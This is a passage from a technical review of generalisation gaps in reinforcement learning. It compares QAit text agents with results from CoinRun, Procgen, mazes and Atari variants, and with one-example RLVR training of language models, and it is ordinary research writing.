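An agent may need less information to choose a good command than to predict its return. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) illustrate this in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Both levels open with essentially the same scene, and the correct move in both is to go right. Their agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the opening scene is worth about 7.9 in the first level and 6.1 in the second. The agent can predict these values from the opening scene only by recognising the level, for instance by its background colour.

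The same problem arises in QAit's houses. If the only door from the backyard leads south, the first move is the same whether the soda is in the next room or the farthest one, but the expected return differs. A network trained to predict returns in a small set of houses can therefore reduce its prediction error by memorising which house it is in.

Raileanu and Fergus found that PPO agents trained on more levels, from 200 to 10,000, did better on new levels but predicted values less accurately. They interpret this as a sign that accurate value predictions depend on memorised details. The correlation is fairly weak evidence for that, because more levels would make values harder to memorise whether or not memorising them harmed the policy.

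Their experiments with a new algorithm, DAAC, are stronger evidence. PPO normally uses one network for both the policy and the value estimates. DAAC uses two, and trains the policy network to predict the *advantage* of an action instead:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. Subtracting it removes much of the effect of a level's length. With PPO's score on new levels set to 100, DAAC scored 162.3. PPG, another algorithm that partly separates the policy from the value estimates, scored higher than DAAC on training levels (144.5 against 131.0, relative to PPO) but lower on new ones (152.2). In four games, Raileanu and Fergus also tested versions that kept the single network or predicted values instead of advantages, and both did worse than DAAC on new levels.

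These results show that a policy-gradient method can also overfit through its value estimates. Toledo and colleagues' REINFORCE agent shares its encoder and one further layer between the policy and the baseline, so it should be vulnerable too. It memorised the houses when trained on ten, but learned to search when trained on 500, so sharing a network with a value estimate can't be enough to cause QAit's poor results. The iMRC agents don't fit this explanation well either. A2C shares nearly all its parameters between policy and value, but DQN, which depends entirely on value estimates, generalised better.

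### Learning values from other estimates

Value-based agents may also memorise because of how they learn their estimates. Q-learning updates each estimate towards a target that includes another estimate, a practice called *bootstrapping*. REINFORCE uses the full return from the episode instead. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that bootstrapping pushes a network towards memorising.

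Their argument divides the value function into components. Smooth components change little from one state to the next, while rough ones change sharply. Each has a number $\lambda_i$, which is 1 for a component that is the same everywhere and can be as low as −1 for one that flips sign at every step. When the estimates are in a table and the policy is fixed, the error in each component after training time $t$ is

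$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\, \exp\!\big(-t\,(1 - \gamma\lambda_i)\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, after one unit of time the smoothest component still has about 90% of its error, and the roughest has only 15%. If the agent learned from full returns, every component would have 37% left. Bootstrapping therefore fits sharp, local differences before the broad patterns that might apply to a new item. Lyle and colleagues argue that a neural network that fits sharp differences early becomes worse at applying what it learns in one state to other states.

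To test this, Lyle and colleagues measured how much a training step on one state changes a network's output for other states. In a lookup table, updating one state leaves the others unchanged. DQN agents trained on Atari games with frequent rewards became more like lookup tables than untrained networks were, while those trained without rewards did not. On Procgen, DAAC's value network was more table-like than the policy networks, at least early in training. QAit's discovery bonus also gives frequent rewards, so its DQN agents may have had the same problem, though Lyle and colleagues did not test them.

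A possible remedy is to train a new network to imitate the finished agent. The new network learns from a fixed target and skips the early stage of fitting rough estimates. Lyle and colleagues tried this with PPO agents trained on ten levels of each Procgen game, and imitation clearly improved scores on new levels in five games. In a later thesis, Lyle adds that imitation helps little on tasks unlike the training environment.

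Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, tested related ideas in a task that, like QAit, requires an agent to find evidence before answering. The agent first sees only a small window at the centre of an image, and can move the window or name what the image shows. The researchers trained agents with Double DQN and with REINFORCE, and measured whether a training step on one example also helped with others. With enough training images, the Double DQN agents whose updates helped other examples least tended to have the largest generalisation gaps.

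In separate tests on Atari games, Bengio and colleagues found that relying less on bootstrapping made the updates for neighbouring states more alike, which supports the idea that bootstrapping is partly responsible. But in the value-based experiments, the number of training images had by far the strongest correlation with the generalisation gap, stronger than −0.91.

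## How the gap compares with deep reinforcement learning in video games and mazes

Much of the evidence on generalisation gaps comes from video games and mazes, where a program can generate thousands of levels to use as training items. Agents memorise small training sets there too, but unlike QAit's value-based agents, they usually learn something that helps on new levels. With enough training levels, the gap nearly closes.

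### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character and ends the level. The coin is the only reward, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels in which it gets the coin.

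They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps each on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply in which levels almost never repeated. They ran each experiment five times, with a new training set each time. They compared Nature-CNN, a small image-processing network that earlier researchers had used for Atari games, with IMPALA-CNN, a deeper one. The table gives each network's scores as percentages, with training levels first and held-out levels second.

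| Training levels | Nature-CNN | Gap | IMPALA-CNN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 / 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 / 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 / 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |
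| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting with Nature-CNN as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. IMPALA-CNN has about the same gap at 4,000 levels as Nature-CNN has at 16,000, so the number of levels an agent needs depends heavily on its network. With only 100 levels, however, using IMPALA-CNN makes no difference.

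As the number of training levels rises from 100 to 16,000, IMPALA-CNN's gap shrinks by 32.5 points, 31.2 of which come from better play on new levels. Lower training scores account for about a third of Nature-CNN's reduction and most of the reduction for QAit's DQN agents.

Cobbe and colleagues found a larger gap in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it and needs a recurrent memory. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap fell below one point only at 64,000 mazes. QAit's agent also cannot see most of its world at once, yet with 500 training houses, REINFORCE's test accuracy on location questions was within about four points of its training accuracy. Those houses shared one map, so the agent never had to find its way around an unfamiliar layout.

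### Procgen and MiniGrid

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the method to the 16 games of Procgen. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game the agents strongly overfitted small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Such experiments need a lot of computing, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, close to the point where agents begin to generalise. They recommended 200 levels for an easier version of the games, which needs about an eighth of the computing. Researchers still use the 200-level test, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

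In a further experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play the levels in a fixed order. Agents began every episode on the same first level, moved on when they succeeded, and went back to the start when they failed. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels and rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. Many Atari games have a similar structure, so a rising score in them can mostly reflect memorisation.

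More variety can also make training easier. In many Procgen games, training scores rise once the training set passes a certain size. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to easier levels, which teach skills the agent can then use on harder ones. In each of eight games, they also trained an agent on only one difficult level, and its average score after 200 million steps was zero. QAit's attribute questions include few easy ones that could teach the agent such skills.

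The games differ greatly in how well agents generalise. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels and expressed their scores on Cobbe and colleagues' scale, where 0 is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best possible. After 25 million steps, agents scored 0.45 on training levels and 0.41 on new ones in StarPilot, a shooting game. In FruitBot, where a robot collects fruit, they scored 0.84 and 0.66. CoinRun agents trained for 8 million steps scored 0.15 and 0.14, but this gap was tiny only because they had learned very little.

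The result closest to QAit's comes from Heist, a game where the player collects coloured keys in a maze, opens locks and steals a gem. An agent earns 10 points for the gem and nothing otherwise. Keshari's agents averaged 6.94 points on training levels, which means they solved about 69% of them. On new levels they averaged 3.00, no better than the 3.15 earned by pressing buttons at random. When Keshari increased training from 8 to 25 million steps, the training score rose by 2.5 points and the score on new levels by 0.1, though the runs also differed in the amount of parallel play.

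Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, estimate that about 1,000 levels are enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes, while Procgen needs more than 10,000. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of Procgen's levels, which is plausible, but they did not train the same agent on both. Their Procgen curves cover two games and come from Cobbe and colleagues' PPO agents, while the MiniGrid agents also learned by imitation and received bonuses for exploring. Changing only the network made a fourfold difference in CoinRun, so these thresholds depend on the agent as well as the game.

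Cobbe and colleagues also used Procgen to compare a policy-gradient method, PPO, with a value-based one, Rainbow. With unlimited levels, PPO learned consistently across the games, while Rainbow did much better in several and poorly in others. Rainbow had struggled to learn anything useful with its usual settings until they averaged its updates over eight parallel copies. QAit's value-based agents also did poorly with unlimited houses, perhaps partly because their training was unstable.

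### Memorising random rewards in mazes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) measured how much an agent can memorise when there is no rule to learn. They trained agents with A3C, a policy-gradient method closely related to A2C, in grid mazes containing objects that give positive or negative rewards. The maximum total reward in each maze is 2.1. A random player scores below zero because of a penalty for running out of time.

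They then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half. The flips were fixed for each training maze, so an object's reward stayed the same between visits, but its appearance no longer indicated its value. An agent could do well in these mazes only by remembering which objects gave positive rewards in each one. The new mazes kept the ordinary rewards. The table gives training scores, then held-out scores, for the simplest type of maze.

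| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

Agents trained on 100 mazes get a perfect training score under both kinds of reward, but on new mazes one group scores 1.2 and the other −0.6. The training score therefore doesn't indicate whether an agent has learned a rule.

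The results for 1,000 mazes also show that a network able to memorise its training mazes does not always do so. Under random rewards, the network memorised nearly everything about 1,000 mazes. It had the same capacity under ordinary rewards, yet it scored 2.0 on new mazes, so it had learned a rule that works on any maze. With only ten training mazes it did not learn that rule, although the rule would have worked equally well on them.

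QAit's attribute questions resemble the random rewards. If an agent never tests whether ghargh is edible, the answer is as arbitrary to it as the sign of a flipped reward, and the agent can only memorise it. In both cases, training performance eventually falls as the number of items grows. But a QAit agent could discover the answer by testing the object, whereas nothing in a new maze could have helped the randomly rewarded agents do well.

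Zhang and colleagues also tested whether randomness prevents memorising. They used *sticky actions*, where the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. Agents trained this way still fitted random rewards almost perfectly. Agents trained without sticky actions still scored well on their training mazes when the researchers added sticky actions at test time, even if these agents failed on new mazes. A fixed list of moves would fail with so many repeated actions, so the agents must have stored something more flexible, such as which way to go from each position. Testing agents with added noise on games they have trained on is therefore a poor way to detect memorised routes.

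### Small changes to Atari games

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default versions of four Atari games and tested it on variants that the designers had built into the cartridges. These variants are a harder test than new levels from the same generator because they change the game's rules, speeds or appearance.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN averaged 31.4 points in the default game after 50 million frames. In a variant where the only change is that some cars speed up and slow down, it scored 15.8, about half the 29.9 that DQN scored when trained on that variant from the start. In another variant, with buses and heavier, faster traffic, it scored 0.2. A program that repeats the best single action, presumably moving up, scores 5.0 there. The same kind of program scores 23.0 in the default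 game, so most of DQN's 31.4 points can be earned without looking at the traffic.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested saved versions of the network from throughout training. In two of the three Freeway variants, the score rose and then fell as DQN continued to train on the default game. Early training produced behaviour that helped in the variants, and later training replaced it with behaviour specific to the default game.

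### The results on one scale

A common scale makes these results easier to compare with QAit's:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

Chance here means roughly what an agent can score without observing the game. It is about 50% for attribute questions and 17.8% for location questions, where the agent always answers "shed". Cobbe and colleagues measured chance for Procgen by training agents with the screen hidden. Those agents scored 5 points out of 10 in Procgen's version of CoinRun, so the table uses 50% for the original game too. For the mazes with ordinary rewards, the table uses 0, which is slightly too high and makes the positive scores look a little worse. The table leaves out the Atari variants because they are not drawn from the same distribution as the training game.

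| Task and agent | Training items | Training / held-out | Chance | Maximum | Normalised | What the agent can memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAit attribute, DQN | 10 houses | 100 / 51.8 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 / 0.04 | A yes or no for each question |
| QAit attribute, DQN | 500 houses | 70.0 / 53.4 | 50 | 100 | 0.40 / 0.07 | A yes or no for each question |
| QAit location, DQN | 10 houses | 65.4 / 18.0 | 17.8 | 100 | 0.58 / 0.00 | A route to each object |
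| QAit location, REINFORCE | 10 houses | 100 / 23.0 | 17.8 | 100 | 1.00 / 0.06 | A route to each object |
| QAit location, REINFORCE | 500 houses | 99.0 / 94.8 | 17.8 | 100 | 0.99 / 0.94 | A route to each object |
| Zhang and colleagues' mazes | 10 mazes | 2.1 / −0.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.00 / −0.05 | Routes and the objects that pay |
| Zhang and colleagues' mazes | 1,000 mazes | 2.1 / 2.0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.00 / 0.95 | Routes and the objects that pay |
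| CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | 100 levels | 99.4 / 66.6 | 50 | 100 | 0.99 / 0.33 | Moves and their timing |
| CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | 16,000 levels | 98.0 / 97.8 | 50 | 100 | 0.96 / 0.96 | Moves and their timing |
| FruitBot, PPO | 200 levels | 26.9 / 21.0 | −1.5 | 32.4 | 0.84 / 0.66 | Paths through gaps in walls |
| Heist, PPO | 200 levels | 6.9 / 3.0 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.53 / −0.08 | Routes to keys, locks and gem |

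Text and maze agents trained on ten items can both get perfect training scores and learn almost nothing that transfers. With several hundred or a thousand items, REINFORCE on location questions and A3C in mazes do nearly as well on new items as on practised ones. But for DQN on attribute questions, adding more houses lowers the training score without raising the held-out score.

Smaller differences between tasks in the table mean little, because the choice of chance level alone can change a result considerably. Keshari found that random button-pressing earns about 3.3 points out of 10 in Procgen's CoinRun, while an agent trained without screen input earns 5. If chance in the original game were 33% instead of 50%, the normalised held-out score after 100 levels would rise from 0.33 to 0.50.

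The rule for choosing actions can matter even more. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari's trained agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, below random play's 1.17. Keshari suggests that agents without randomness may get stuck, as QAit's value-based agents often did, though the experiments don't isolate the cause. DQN and REINFORCE in the table also differ in this rule.

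A CoinRun level also isn't equivalent to a QAit house, because a level is a single task and a house can supply about 240 attribute questions. QAit's agents had less practice too, issuing at most 16 million commands in training, one sixteenth of the number of steps each CoinRun agent took. In FruitBot, a normalised score of 0.66 means that the agent's points were two thirds of the way from chance to the highest score, not that it completed two thirds of the levels.

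### Why text questions are easier to memorise

A yes-or-no question gives an agent a much shorter route to reward than a video game level does. The word "ghargh" identifies the question, and the agent then needs to recall only one bit. An agent may recognise a practised CoinRun level from its appearance, but it still has to make a long series of well-timed moves, which takes even a near-perfect player between 50 and 500 steps. The obstacles are also visible, so reacting to them may be no harder than remembering them.

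*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents generalised well in simulated tasks once the training data were varied enough, but overfitted more when they observed natural images. It attributes the better results to simulations having little noise and few misleading patterns. Photographs contain many incidental details that an agent could use to recognise a training item, much as it could use an invented word in a QAit question.

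A partly learned skill also raises the score more in most video games than in QAit. An agent that has learned to run right and jump will finish some new CoinRun levels. In QAit, an agent that finds the ghargh and picks it up, but never tries to eat it, still gets only half of its edibility questions right. Held-out accuracy can therefore stay at 50% while the agent is making progress. Heist is more like QAit because the agent gets no reward until it has completed a chain of steps, and the held-out score there also stayed at chance.

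### Dropout, weight decay, augmentation and larger networks

Regularisation covers changes to training that discourage a network from fitting details of its training data. *Dropout* switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network can't depend on just a few of them. *Weight decay*, also called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. *Data augmentation* alters the training images, for instance by cropping them or covering parts with coloured rectangles.

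Cobbe and colleagues tested dropout, weight decay and data augmentation on CoinRun agents with 500 training levels. They also tested batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Each method improved play on new levels. Even at its best rate, 10%, dropout reduced the gap less than weight decay did. Combining augmentation, weight decay and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using the best of them alone, which suggests they address much the same problem.

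Randomising the agent's actions, or giving it a larger entropy bonus, helped more than any of these. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that randomness did not stop agents from memorising, because an agent can memorise its training levels and still benefit from randomness on new ones. It may have practised in more varied situations, or it may be less likely to get stuck. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, random starting positions improved held-out scores a little, even though agents could still fit random rewards.

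Farebrother and colleagues combined dropout with weight decay for DQN in the Atari variants. The held-out score rose from 15.8 to 20.6 in the Freeway variant with changing car speeds and from 258.9 to 456.0 in one Space Invaders variant, but fell from 43.4 to 31.0 in Breakout. In the two hardest Freeway variants, it rose from 0.2 to 5.8 and from 0.1 to 4.4. Repeating a single action scores 5.0 and 4.2 in those two variants, so the improvement may reflect little more than learning to keep moving up.

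The benefit was larger when the agents trained further on the new variant. After another 50 million frames on a harder variant of Hero, a game set in a maze of caves, the network first trained with regularisation scored 4,105 and the one first trained without it scored 497. A network trained from scratch on that variant scored 1,425 after the same number of frames.

Augmentation is harder to apply in reinforcement learning than in image recognition. The update for a policy-gradient method assumes that the agent chose its action after seeing a particular image, and altering the image afterwards makes that assumption false. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore left PPO's own objective unchanged and subtracted two penalties from it:

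$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the altered version of image $s$, $G_\pi$ measures how much the action probabilities differ between $s$ and $f(s)$, and $G_V$ is the squared difference between the two value estimates. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalties. The objective penalises the agent whenever an irrelevant change to the image changes its behaviour.

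On Procgen, with 200 levels per game and PPO's average set to 100, an agent that also learned which alteration suited each game scored 118.9 on training levels and 139.7 on new ones. Using the best alteration for each game without the penalties gave 109.1 and 131.3. Choosing alterations at random, with the penalties, gave 99.5 and 103.4, so alterations help when the details they change are irrelevant to the game.

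Larger networks also tend to generalise better, even though they can memorise more. With 500 CoinRun levels, replacing Nature-CNN with IMPALA-CNN cut the gap from 27.3 points to 18.9, and a larger version of IMPALA-CNN did better still. In Procgen, doubling and quadrupling the width of IMPALA-CNN's layers improved scores on held-out levels, while Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a network's structure matters as well as its size. After training on 100 ordinary mazes, a plain network that connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next scored 0.9 on new mazes. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, scored 1.2, and a larger convolutional network scored 1.4. The larger one was also better at memorising 10,000 mazes with random rewards (1.6 against 1.2). It still generalised better,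 probably because its filters suit a game in which an object gives the same reward wherever it is.

Researchers have tried similar methods on some text agents. The nearest examples are Toledo and colleagues' entropy bonus and Chaudhury and colleagues' deletion of irrelevant words, but neither shows what dropout or weight decay would do in QAit. A close equivalent of Raileanu and colleagues' method would be to penalise the agent for changing its behaviour when the program renames the invented objects.

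Regularisation can help most where an agent has learned a skill that works only on its training items, as REINFORCE did on location questions with ten houses. It is much less likely to help with the attribute questions, where agents failed even when they had almost nothing to memorise.

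## Pretrained language models trained on very few questions

QAit's agents, like those in the video games and mazes, had to learn most of what they needed from reward. A language model starts with far more knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Training it on very few questions can therefore have a very different result. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model on a single mathematics question. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 questions, including that one, produced the same score.

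### From a checked answer to a training signal

Wang and colleagues used *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An episode is one written response, and each action is one *token*, a word or piece of a word. Unlike QAit's agents, the model doesn't have to search for evidence, because the question contains everything it needs.

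Their main algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. GRPO needs no second trained component to supply REINFORCE's baseline, because the model answers the same question several times and the algorithm compares the answers with one another. If $G$ responses receive the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

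Each update makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

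| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A question gives no reward signal if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tries to get more out of solved questions by constructing wrong answers to pair with the correct ones. In a preliminary run, 443 more training questions became solved within 80 steps, while accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a hard school competition, rose from 22.1% to 32.7%.

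Unsolved questions are harder for the model to learn. If it succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^8$, which is only 0.8% when $p$ is one in a thousand. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found in an artificial task that the outcome of training depended on the expected number of groups containing a success. When that number was near the threshold, chance determined the result, so a single run could mislead in either direction.

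### Two million answers to one question

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on mathematical text. Wang and colleagues filled each training batch with 128 copies of the question and sampled eight responses to each copy. Over 2,000 steps, the model answered the same question about two million times. A QAit agent trained on one house encountered each attribute question about 830 times, so the language model had much more opportunity to memorise.

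The question described most fully is about the pressure of wind on a sail, which is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, $P = kAV^3$. The model has to find $k = 1/256$ and then $V = \sqrt[3]{2048}$, about 12.7. The dataset's answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. At a rate of 6.3%, about 41% of groups contain a rewarded answer, so there was plenty of signal from the start.

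The 73.6% came from training on a geometry question. Wang and colleagues also averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, and training on the geometry question raised the model's average from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on the 1,209 questions raised it to 35.9%, and training on the sail and geometry questions together raised it to 36.6%. Each trained version's score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the same six benchmarks, so these scores are inflated.

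To choose the questions, the researchers first trained the model on all 1,209 and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied during training. The choice of a single question mattered less than one might expect. They trained on 14 questions individually, and each of the 12 that the model could solve at least sometimes raised its MATH500 score by between 28.0 and 38.4 points.

The improvement also had little to do with the topic of the question. After the model was trained on the geometry question, its accuracy on MATH500's algebra problems rose from 37.1% to 89.5%, while its accuracy on the geometry problems rose only from 39.0% to 63.4%.

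### Improvement after the question is solved

Training accuracy on both questions came close to 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising. With the sail question, the six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry question, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement *post-saturation generalisation*.

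Wang and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to occasional failures, since a question the model solved every time would have zero advantage. The entropy bonus used in training keeps the model varying its responses, and some of the variations fail. If the model is right 99.5% of the time, about 4% of groups contain an error, or about five of the 128 groups in each step. The table above shows how strongly the algorithm penalises a single failure in such a group. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the policy gradient stayed above zero after step 100, and that without the entropy bonus, test accuracy improved little beyond step 150.

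They suggest that the solved question limits exploration. The bonus encourages the model to try new ways of answering, and the reward penalises those that no longer get the practised question right. This explanation fits the results, but they have not tested it directly.

The pattern resembles *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to do well on new data. But grokking depends heavily on weight decay, which had little effect here. Training on the sail question with the policy-gradient term alone gave 71.8% on MATH500, and adding weight decay gave 71.4%. With weight decay and a penalty for drifting from the original model, but no policy-gradient term, the score was 39.0%.

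The model eventually overfit, after about 1,400 steps on the sail question and 1,800 on the geometry one. By step 1,860, its response to the sail question mixed the correct calculation with meaningless fragments in several languages. That response earned reward, but the model still answered new questions in readable prose and scored 74.0% on MATH500. So memorising a training item need not destroy a general procedure that the model already has. QAit's agents had no such procedure to use when their memorised answers were useless.

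### How much of the skill was there before training

The model could probably already solve many of the test problems, and training on one question about a sail made it do so more reliably, since a single question can't teach algebra, number theory and probability. Wang and colleagues interpret their results this way, and several of their experiments let us estimate how much of the gain did not come from learning from a correct answer. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as percentages.

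| Treatment | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Solved sail question in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy bonus only, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Sail question, reward for format only | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| "Calculate the cube root of 2048", reward for the answer | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| Sail question, reward for the answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 questions, reward for the answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |

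The format reward gives 1 whenever the checking program can find a final answer in the response, whether or not it is correct. Training with this reward alone produced four fifths of the sail question's gain on MATH500 and two thirds of its average gain. Format correction accounts for a similarly large part of the gain from 1,209 questions, for which training with a format reward gave 65.0% on MATH500 and 28.7% on average. One question can match 1,209 partly because both mostly teach the model to give its final answer in a form the program can find.

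"Format" is a slightly misleading name for that fault. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box in only about 60% of its MATH500 responses, but this seems to have lost it few marks. When a second language model read the responses and ignored the box, it judged 35.8% correct, almost exactly the original score. Wang and colleagues found that up to about 40% of the responses ended in repetition, so much of the correction probably consisted of learning to finish a response.

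Better formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. By step 60 of training on the sail question, 97.4% of responses had a boxed answer and MATH500 accuracy was 69.8%. The share with a box did not rise after that, but accuracy reached 74.0% by step 1,860. A 4.2-point rise on 500 problems would be weak evidence by itself, but the comparison in the table also points to an effect beyond format, since rewarding the correct answer beat rewarding format by 5.8 points on average over six benchmarks.

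Training on the entropy bonus alone is an even more extreme test because it uses no reward, so the model gets no information about whether its answers are right. The model still gained 27.4 points on MATH500 in 20 steps, then deteriorated until its output was random and its score was zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain was also format correction, since it is about the same size, but they did not establish this.

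Training on questions that almost never yielded reward had a similar effect. A question with a wrong answer in the dataset raised the MATH500 score by 18.0 points, and one that was too difficult for the model raised it by 9.0 points. These gains presumably came from the entropy bonus, which was part of the standard training. Improvement on new questions after training on one question is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model learned anything from that question.

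The correct answer does matter, however. Wang and colleagues changed the answer to the sail question and trained again. With 12.7 and 12.8, the model scored 73.4% and 74.8% respectively on MATH500. With an implausibly large number that it never guessed, it scored 64.4%, about what the entropy bonus gives alone. With 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, it learned to say 4 every time and scored 57.0%. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model can reach is worse than giving no reward, probably because it strengthens bad reasoning.

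This points to a difference, separate from pretraining, between the sail question and a QAit attribute question. An agent that answers "yes" without looking is right half the time, so training often reinforces a guess. A model is unlikely to guess 12.8 without setting up the equation and solving it, so the responses that earn reward tend to contain steps that also work on other problems. Training on the shortened question about a cube root, which requires fewer of those steps, did little better than training with the format reward.

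The strongest sign that the model already had the skill comes from a test without any training. When Wang and colleagues put the sail question and a solution the model had written into the prompt, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger version of the model, rose from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH500. Reinforcement learning on the same question raised it to 79.2%. Prompting doesn't change the network, so the model must already have been able to solve those problems. A pretrained model's score with a good prompt before training is therefore a fairer baseline than its raw score, just as "always answer shed" was a fairer baseline than random guessing in QAit.

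Longer training on many questions follows much the same pattern. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave models thousands of attempts at each question before and after RLVR. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both versions solved every problem. Across 3,404 questions, one trained model solved 48 that the original never did, but failed to solve 175 that the original had solved at least once. So RLVR can add new solutions, but in these tests it mainly made existing ones more reliable.

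### When one question is not enough

If training on one question mostly brings out existing skill, it should fail where the skill is missing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* with two models and a variant of GRPO. They trained on one mathematics question before testing on MATH500, and on one logic puzzle before testing on SynLogic and Operation. SynLogic contains 35 types of logic puzzle, and Operation requires applying newly defined arithmetic operations. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

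| Model and test | Before | One question | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

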